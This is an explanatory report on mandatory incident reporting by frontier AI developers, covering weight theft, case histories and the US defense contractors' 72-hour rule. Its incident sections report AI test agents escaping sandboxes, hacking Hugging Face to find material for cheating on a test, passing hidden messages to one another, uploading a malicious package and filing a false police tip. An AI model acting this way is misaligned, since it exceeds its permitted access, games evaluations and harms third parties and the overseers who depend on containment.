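# Mandatory reporting of model weight theft and security incidents by frontier AI developers

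## Model weights, security incidents and how a reporting duty works

Several governments now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act includes a similar requirement. Among other events, the three state laws cover some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without the owner's permission.

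A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers. The program determines how the numbers combine with a user's text to produce an answer, an arrangement engineers call the architecture. The numbers start out random. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust each number to make the model's predictions slightly better. By the end, these numbers, which no engineer could have written by hand, encode nearly all of the model's abilities.

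Almost all the cost of a model is in producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million pays for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both models are now several generations old, but someone who stole a current model would still avoid the training cost and pay only to run it. Besides the weights, RAND found that the thief would need only processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

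The copy is not worth quite as much as the original. It comes without the owner's customers, engineers or next model, and a file measured in terabytes needs serious hardware. For some purposes, though, it is better than anything a paying customer gets. An owner can block requests for help with a weapon, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A thief's copy runs with no such supervision. (None of this applies to companies that publish their weights for anyone to download, since they have nothing left to steal.)

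A developer may not notice that someone has stolen its weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place and the service running. Any traces are in the developer's own records, such as which account read the file and how much data left the network. According to RAND, the file's large size gives defenders some advantage because it makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. But a fast connection can move a terabyte in hours, and customers expect the model to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate it. An employee with permission to read the file does not need to break in. The loss becomes obvious if the thief publishes the weights, as when one of Meta's language models leaked online in 2023, but there is very little for the developer to notice if the thief runs the copy on private machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda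 for the field, lists model theft among the incidents that existing response plans mostly fail to cover, with no clear way to detect the theft, trace the culprit or repair the damage.

### Four kinds of event

People use "security incident" loosely, for at least four things that can go wrong at an AI developer. The main subject here is theft of weights. Security specialists call this exfiltration, meaning copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. The thief may be a foreign intelligence officer, a criminal or a member of staff.

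A rival can also exploit a model without access to its weights. The usual method is distillation, in which the rival asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The developer is much better placed after distillation than after a theft of weights. It has records because its own servers produced every answer, it can shut the accounts, and the rival has only an imitation of the model.

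Theft of other secrets covers source code, training data and, above all, methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen methods with stolen weights. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though they can then apply it to every later model. Which loss is worse therefore depends on who the thief is. It is also harder to write a reporting rule for methods, because an important one can leak in a phone call or a chat at a party, and the company may never know when it leaked. Stealing weights can also expose methods, since weights reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

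The remaining kind of event does not involve a thief. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models in an isolated computing environment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how software agents built on the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

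Nobody had broken into OpenAI, while Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion that was ordinary except for the identity of the intruder. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes safety measures, which protect the outside world from an AI system, from security measures, which protect the system from the outside world. By that distinction, the weekend's events were a safety incident at OpenAI and a security incident at Hugging Face. Other industries have often handled the two through separate regulators or reporting systems. The American state laws call both "critical safety incidents" and list stolen weights alongside a model deceiving its developer.

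### The parts of a duty

In a hypothetical case, an intruder copies a developer's weights on 1 March. An analyst notices an old spike in outgoing traffic on 10 May, and the company becomes certain what was taken on 2 June. Whether the company must tell anyone, and by when, depends on seven details of the reporting rule.

A reporting rule has to define which companies it covers. Most current US laws and bills apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same threshold. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order also required developers to tell the federal government about the "ownership and possession" of their weights. A definition based on training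 leaves out companies that only store the weights, such as cloud providers, even if an intruder got in through their systems.

The trigger is the event that creates the duty to report. In California, copying the weights is not enough. Under the definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights count only if death or bodily injury results. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The company in the example could therefore lawfully stay silent, at least under that clause. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Whether a mandatory rule should cover near misses is one of the main disputes in the field. A very low threshold, however, would overwhelm the authority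 with trivial reports.

The clock consists of the time allowed for a report and the moment when that time starts to run. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows 72 hours. If the 72 hours ran from 1 March, the company could not meet the limit, because it knew nothing for 70 days. Security people call that gap between entry and detection the dwell time. If they ran from 2 June, the rule would reward a company for being slow to reach a conclusion. Some rules therefore start the clock at reasonable belief, when the known facts make an incident likely, which here would be 10 May or soon after. Such rules are hard to draft. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template for incident reports has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but formally defines none of them.

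The contents of a report depend on when it is due. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard template that, according to Sidhu and colleagues, includes the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. Hardly any company could complete it within three days. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased duty may suit severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. Even at the later stage, the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. After a theft of weights, an authority would presumably want to know which model was stolen and whether the thief got a complete copy.

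Who receives a report matters more here than in most reporting systems, because the report itself is sensitive. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list what a government body needs before developers should confide in it: the ability to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand the reports, the legal power and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They say governments have yet to develop this combination.

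A rule also has to specify what the authority may do with the report. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency take part in changing the developer's security procedures after an incident. This is a strong form of accountability, which Wei and Heim warn is hard to combine with learning from incidents. Few reporting systems achieve both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer what they know. A common compromise is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how far an authority or a court can use a report against the company that made it.

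The last part of a reporting duty is the penalty for failing to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that mature regimes outside AI combine a deadline, a named authority and fines for failing to notify. For AI, the survey found no rule in 78 of its 105 entries on serious incident reporting. Even a large fine has a weakness when weights are stolen, because someone has to discover that the company didn't report the theft, and in the invented case only the company and the thief know about it.

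### Arguments for and against

The case for a duty also begins with that weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most of the available information about developers' practices is information they chose to release. Much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on others, such as the target of a cyberattack that the thief runs with it, or another developer with the same security flaw. A company thinking only of itself will weigh the embarrassment and lawsuits that reporting could bring against a benefit that goes largely to others. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), published before any of the state laws existed, explains that each developer expects sharing its incidents to hurt its reputation, especially when it cannot trust competitors to share theirs, so they all keep quiet. A legal duty would change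 these incentives for all developers at once.

Opponents can object to the cost of reporting, and American cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal incident reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, spread over 22 agencies. But one more report is a small expense for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so this seems to be an argument for simpler rules more than for having none. A stronger objection is that reporting would distract the security team in the hours after a discovery, when its members are trying to shut the intruder out and are the only people who could write the report. Arnold and Llerena answer that the law could require a brief notice at first and a full account once the emergency is over, or when officials request one. That seems to meet most of the objection.

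The worry that the report will leak is harder to dismiss. An account of how someone stole a set of weights could help another thief do the same, and an agency that collects such accounts from every leading developer becomes a target. Wei and Heim make the general point that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, whereas sharing safety hazards is essential to learning from them. A first notice need not describe the weakness, which reduces the risk. A later report would have to describe it for anyone to learn from the incident, and the security of that report would then depend on the agency.

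A duty to report does nothing about a theft that the company has not noticed.

### Telling an authority and telling the public

Much of the alarm about leaks comes from confusing confidential reports to an authority with disclosure to the public. A law can require one without the other, but California's requires both. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report on each new model, and must report critical safety incidents to state agencies.

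Public disclosure is most familiar from data breaches, where a company must notify customers whose details it has lost. Those customers can then protect themselves, for example by changing a password or watching a bank account. Ordinary people can take no such step when model weights are stolen, and an announcement might alert a thief who believed the copying had gone unnoticed. These are fair reasons to keep a report confidential at first.

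Keeping incident reports confidential can limit how much outside experts help. Arnold and Llerena note that such experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, contributed a great deal to understanding the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it openly. Kolt and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers that contribute safety information receive it from one another, while commercially sensitive details go only to government. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that no mandatory public disclosure regime for such events was in force in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. It added that the other developers' silence did not necessarily mean they had had none.

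## Incidents at AI developers and who was told

Few security failures at AI developers are publicly known, and hardly any were disclosed because a law required it. Companies published some themselves. Others became public through a journalist's source, or because whoever had the files put them online. Companies often knew about a failure long before anyone outside did, but sometimes they were the last to find out.

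### Leaks and intrusions before July 2026

One of the two best-known leaks of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers who applied for a copy. About a week later, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. There was no sign that anyone had broken into Meta, and the most likely source was someone who had received the files legitimately. Meta seems to have learned of the leak at about the same time as the public. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risks before releasing the model.

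In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model to Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and enthusiasts spent several days debating its origin. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed on X that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, which an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked. He did not demand that the uploader remove it, and suggested only that Mistral might get some credit.

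A confidential report to an authority would have added little in either case, since the leaker had already made the leak public. Neither model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The hacker took no model weights and did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, as Fortune (2024) noted, and did not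 think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024.

OpenAI's reason for staying silent, that no customer data was stolen, would make more sense for a retailer than for a company whose most valuable secrets have nothing to do with customers. OpenAI may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but it reached that view without giving an agency with its own intelligence on foreign hackers the chance to check it.

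In April 2026, a handful of people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted to a selected group of organisations. The group, which met in a private Discord channel, was using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that two things helped the group guess where the model was running: one member's work as a contractor for Anthropic, and information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg, which broke the story later that month, reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

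Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not say whether it had known before Bloomberg asked. The group still had access when the story ran, which suggests that Anthropic had not known. The group could use the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could end the incident by cutting off the group's access.

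### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems by OpenAI's test agents before OpenAI did. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after detecting and stopping the intrusion. An autonomous system of AI agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords, keys and the like). Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and was still checking whether it had lost any customer data. It had reported the breach to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents they were or which model they used.

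OpenAI also did not know that its own systems were involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's later technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, and less than six hours later staff began shutting down the hacking test responsible. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

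Two days from alert to publication is fast. The alert itself, though, came six days after the intrusion had ended and eleven days after the agents had got onto the internet, and it was not the first warning:

- In May agents began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this, and saw agents going online when they should not have been able to.
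- On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the same hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline, and the next day they told its vendor, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had used.
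- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were at the time, and conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The damage was also larger than it first seemed. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets there on 19 July. Neither company described any theft of model weights.

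OpenAI informed Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had misused. It also briefed its board's safety committee, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) mentioned no report to a government in the account it posted on 21 July or in the following week's updates, and state law arguably did not require one, as Arnold and Llerena concluded. Hugging Face had reported the incident to the authorities before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint once it knew.

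The details came out in stages, partly under pressure. OpenAI's first post named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", leaving it unclear whether the second model would soon go on sale too. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, the head of CSET, who wanted far more information so that others could learn from the case. On 28 July OpenAI explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also named Artifactory as the product with the flaw, which Hugging Face had not done, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

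Arnold and Llerena wanted a law that would require OpenAI to say, among other things, how long detection had taken and whether anything similar had happened before. The technical report gave both answers, and the second reflected badly on OpenAI. Voluntary disclosure therefore eventually produced more than the date and short summary that the state laws require, but only when OpenAI was ready and after the breach had become widely known. If a developer's agents had broken into a less watchful company, the developer might not have faced these questions.

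### Anthropic's searches of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have got online and found three incidents in which the model had reached the open internet from the test environment. Anthropic published the result on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, without naming the organisations that Claude had broken into. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the environment connected to the internet.

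*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic did not know about those two intrusions either until it went looking, which it did because a competitor had admitted to an incident of its own.

A wider search found more incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that by September Anthropic had reviewed 481 million transcripts and had four incidents to report. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In another, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, and it agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It also judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

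In October Anthropic reported milder misbehaviour, at least some of it in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, with instructions to make up and carry out an example task for each. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, it filled in the form. It wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went to spam and no detective saw it.

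The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The White House told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. If that date covers the tip, it went unnoticed for more than two months, and Anthropic then took another week or two to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the second delay, to three days.

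The State Department learned on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It published its report late on 9 October without naming the agencies, at the request of some of those affected.

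The White House responded the same day through its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, which declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". The statement did not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately", and Curi and colleagues noted that it left the penalties unclear. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute.

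Even the companies that disclose the most publish only a small part of what they investigate. Two weeks before Anthropic's October report, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. These cases concern model behaviour, not weight theft, and most are presumably trivial. OpenAI's public list that month contained six reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists a further case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reportedly took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

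### What companies have promised to tell governments

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. A few of these frameworks mention governments, mostly in connection with what a model can do. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard. Google DeepMind made a weaker commitment in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

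Neither promise would oblige the company to report the theft of a model. A government that received Anthropic's notice would learn that a dangerous model existed, but not whether a copy had been stolen. xAI's 2025 framework came closer to incident reporting, since it listed notifying law enforcement among the steps the company might take if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. xAI would decide whether a theft of weights counted as such a threat.

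OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face breach have a similar gap. The company is writing a protocol for incidents in which models misbehave, with severity levels, named teams and rules about who can halt a test. The protocol will also set out who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". That wording could include a government agency whose website an agent had misused, but it is harder to read as covering an agency that was not affected and needs to know about the incident.

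Companies can rewrite all of these promises whenever they like, and an outsider has no means of checking whether a company kept one.

### The cases that involved weights

| Case | Did weights get out? | Who made it public | Known contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | The leaker | Senators wrote to Meta afterwards |
| OpenAI's messaging systems, 2023 | No | New York Times, 2024 | None; OpenAI did not tell the FBI |
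| Mistral's older model, 2024 | Yes, a compressed copy | The leaker, then Mistral | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No, only use of the model | Bloomberg | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None reported | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face told law enforcement |
| Claude's hacking tests, 2026 | None reported | Anthropic | None known |
| Claude on government websites, 2026 | No | Philadelphia police and Anthropic | Anthropic told the agencies and the White House |

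Weights leaked in two of the seven cases, and both times the leaker gave the files away. The table has no example of a spy or criminal copying a frontier model's weights and keeping them, which is the event that worries governments most.

Undisclosed thefts cannot be counted, so the gaps in the table are very weak evidence of how many there have been. All seven cases surfaced because someone had a reason to speak or left something for others to find. Leakers wanted an audience, reporters had sources, and Hugging Face saw an intruder in its own systems. Anthropic could search transcripts for its own model's actions because it had logged all of them. A careful thief with a copy of the weights gives the developer none of these chances to discover the theft, and a developer that does notice an incident can decide not to tell anyone outside the company, as OpenAI did in 2023.

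Nobody has published evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The weights are a large file, guarded much more closely than a chat system, so secret thefts are not necessarily common. The true number could be zero or several.

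## The defense contractors' 72-hour rule

The AI reporting laws are too new to show how companies behave under them, but a rule for US defense contractors has a much longer record. These contractors keep military drawings, test data and software on their own networks. Foreign intelligence services want the files, and a contractor that has lost some may prefer not to report it. The Defense Department deals with this through a standard contract clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Contractors know it by its number in the department's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause, which dates in its present broad form from 2015, gives a contractor 72 hours from discovering a cyber incident to report it.

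### What the clause requires

The clause protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but subject to a law or government policy that restricts who may see it. Much of it is technical information with a military or space use, such as engineering drawings or source code. Information is covered if the department supplied it and either marked it or named it in the contract, or if the contractor produced or collected it while doing the work. A compliance guide on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, warns contractors to work out for themselves which data qualifies and where they store it. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) quotes an anonymous industry source who says this can be difficult because agencies do not always mark such information clearly.

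Suppose a firm making missile parts finds that someone has logged in to its file server with a stolen password. Under the clause, this is a cyber incident if it led to a "compromise" or had "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on the system or the files. A compromise includes any case in which unauthorised copying "may have occurred". The firm must therefore report even if it has no proof that the intruder took a drawing and no one has been harmed. California's AI law, by contrast, counts a theft of weights as an incident only if death or injury follows. The clause's definition covers only actions "through the use of computer networks", so it probably excludes an engineer who photographs the drawing with a phone.

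Once the firm has discovered the incident, it has these duties:

1. It reviews its systems for evidence of compromise, identifying the computers, data and user accounts involved. The review extends to other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached.
2. It reports to the department through a web portal within 72 hours. Filing requires a digital certificate that the department has approved, so a firm without one has to get that first.
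3. If it finds and isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to the department's Cyber Crime Center, known as DC3. The clause specifically tells firms not to send it to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract.
4. It keeps exact copies, or images, of the affected systems, along with records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after filing the report. This gives the department time to ask for them.
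5. On request, it gives the department any further information or equipment that a forensic analysis needs.
6. If the department decides to assess the damage, the firm hands over the material it has kept.

The 72-hour limit applies only to the report. The clause has no deadline for finishing the review, and none for a second, fuller report.

In return, the department promises to protect information that identifies the firm or reveals its trade secrets, with wide exceptions. It may share this information with organisations whose missions the incident could affect, with counterintelligence and law enforcement, and with other defense companies for defensive purposes. The incident report legally counts as information created for the department, so the department may also release it for any other lawful government purpose.

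A prime contractor, which deals directly with the department, must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves covered information. The subcontractor then reports straight to the department and gives the prime contractor only the report number assigned by the portal. The prime contractor learns that an incident occurred and can ask for more information. Cloud providers that store covered information for a contractor must also meet the reporting, preservation and access requirements. Many AI rules, by contrast, do not cover companies that only store a model.

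The clause, 252.204-7012, has barely changed during two years of revisions to federal purchasing rules. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* reports that the Defense Department renumbered neighbouring clauses in early 2026 but left this one the same. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, puts the policy behind the clause in a new section, 240.370, but keeps the clause's number and the 72 hours. (A class deviation is an instruction to contracting officers to depart from the printed regulations, and the Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.)

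### Reporting without confessing

A firm that reports an intrusion is telling its customer that its defenses failed, though the same contract obliges it to provide "adequate security". Under the department's policy, a reported incident must not, "by itself", count as evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security or otherwise broke the clause. The contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the firm complied, and must weigh the incident as part of an overall assessment.

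This protection is modest. The report can still prompt an inspection, and inspectors can find that the firm had neglected its security for years. The rule also addresses the officials who manage contracts and does not mention prosecutors or courts.

Prosecutors can also use the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid by the government can owe up to three times what the government lost, plus penalties. A private person, often an employee, can bring the case and receive a share of the money. Starks reports that the government has increasingly used the Act since 2022 against contractors with poor cybersecurity. In a typical case, the contractor falsely told the department that it met the required standard, a long list of controls called NIST SP 800-171.

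In March 2025, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. The company had given itself a score of 104 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant later told it that the true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena.

The government was punishing the false score and would have had a case even without a breach, so a contractor with an honest score has fairly little to fear from reporting one. Contractors with inflated scores are more likely to have been hacked, but they have a good reason not to report it, because the investigation that follows a report is likely to uncover the lie.

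The department had planned to rely less on contractors' own scores by requiring more firms to use an outside assessor from November 2026 under its certification programme, CMMC. The July class deviation suspended that step, required contracting officers to remove outside-assessment requirements from existing contracts, and left self-assessment in place. For most firms, the main check on a false score is therefore still the chance that an employee or investigator notices it.

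### How complete and how prompt the reports are

In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *DOD Cybersecurity*, a review of how the clause was working. It counts over 1,500 mandatory reports from contractors between September 2015 and the end of 2021, or about 240 a year. Contractors also voluntarily sent 4,371 reports about activity that did not meet the threshold. GAO estimated its percentages from a representative sample of the mandatory reports, with a margin of error of up to eight points.

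About 51 percent of the reports arrived more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent arrived more than 20 days after. The records did not show the hour of discovery, so GAO gave contractors the benefit of the doubt and measured against four days instead of three.

Many of the reports were also incomplete. In about 55 percent, the contractor did not know whether the attack had succeeded. About 21 percent did not establish whether the incident had affected covered defense information, which is the main thing the department wants to learn. A similar share did not make clear whether any military programme was involved, and 13 percent lacked a contract reference or the name of a government contact.

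The delays are probably longer than these figures, because they are measured from the discovery date the contractor gave. Officials at DC3 told GAO that some companies date discovery from the end of an internal review that confirms the incident, which can delay the report by several weeks. The clause defines "rapidly report" as within 72 hours of discovery but does not define discovery.

Companies also disagreed about what counts as an incident. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which many large organisations used. According to the DC3 officials, several defense contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or take any data. That seems inconsistent with the definition of an incident, which includes potentially adverse effects.

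GAO could sample only the reports that contractors had filed, so its figures leave out incidents that companies hid or never noticed. The department receives about 240 reports a year and has hundreds of thousands of contractors, but that ratio is weak evidence of underreporting because many contractors hold no covered information.

The DC3 officials thought it unrealistic to expect full information within three days, and said it was generally more important for a report to be complete than fast. Speed matters more in some cases, such as an attack that stops a contractor from supporting military operations. In GAO's discussion groups, company representatives called three days reasonable for an initial report but said they would know little by then.

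The Defense Department lets companies send a quick notice and follow up with a fuller report, but only about 11 percent of reports included a follow-up. DC3 analysts spend a lot of time asking companies for the missing details, and some companies do not reply. A phased reporting duty for AI developers would probably have the same problem if the law set a deadline only for the first report.

DC3 also has no power to enforce the reporting deadline. The contracting officer is responsible for that, but also has to keep the contract running and may see little point in a dispute over a report that came a week late. Some defense contractors have direct connections to the department's network, and GAO found that the government teams monitoring those connections did not pass the incidents they found to DC3. DC3's staff had not known that such reports existed.

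GAO urged the department to look for ways to get more complete and timely reports, and the department agreed with its recommendations. A later GAO audit focused more on the contractors' security than on their reporting. GAO concluded that the department had not done enough to check whether contractors were following the cybersecurity requirements, as Setty (2026) reported in March in *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk*.

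### How 72 hours reached critical infrastructure

In 2022 Congress set the same 72-hour deadline for a far larger group of companies through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers operators of services such as power and water. These companies report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency.

The senators behind it first proposed different deadlines. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a news service for government contractors, reported at the time that Gary Peters and Rob Portman of the Homeland Security Committee proposed 72 hours. It also reported that a rival draft from members of the Intelligence Committee would have allowed only 24 hours and penalized companies that did not report 0.5 percent of their previous year's revenue. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but set a 24-hour limit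 for reporting ransom payments.

The defense clause and the EU's data protection law were obvious precedents, but it is not clear that the senators copied either. The 72-hour figure also does not seem to rest on evidence about how quickly companies can investigate. The industry source in Starks' article called it "largely a policy decision", the product of long discussion between government and business. CIRCIA did change the starting point to when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for the argument about discovery that GAO described.

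More than four years later the duty is still not in force, because CISA must first finalize a detailed rule. It published a proposal in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and held further public meetings in June 2026 after a lapse in its department's funding delayed them. It then missed a September target reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies that commented on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal reporting rules.

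A proposed rule from June 2026 would require contractors across most federal agencies to report unauthorised access to sensitive unclassified information within 72 hours of discovery, a limit chosen to match CIRCIA's. A January 2025 draft had allowed eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Starks reports that the Aerospace Industries Association still objected to 72 hours as difficult and costly, and asked for 30 days.

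### How far the model fits stolen weights

Some parts of the defense clause would carry over easily to AI developers. An investigator needs the same evidence to find out how a thief copied model weights as to investigate a stolen drawing: images of the affected machines, traffic records and any malicious software. The duty to preserve this evidence does not depend on who owns the stolen file, and it would cost the developer little. However, keeping records for 90 days after the report will not help if the copying took place a year earlier and the company has already deleted its logs.

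Who owns the stolen information matters more once the report arrives. The Defense Department supplied or paid for the information its contractors hold, and decided that it was sensitive. It knows which weapon a drawing belongs to and what an enemy could do with it, so it can judge the damage better than the contractor can, and can change the design or its plans. An AI developer owns its weights and usually knows far more than any official about what the model can do, so an authority that hears of a theft would have to ask the developer how serious it was.

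The department can also end the contract or decline to award another. A contractor accepts the reporting duty in exchange for the work, so the government needs no new law to impose it. Only legislation can impose the duty on an AI developer that does not sell to the government, and the pressure to comply has to come from fines. Such a developer worries about customers, investors and lawsuits, so a rule that restrains a contracting officer would not reassure it much. This is one reason some AI bills include broader safe harbours.

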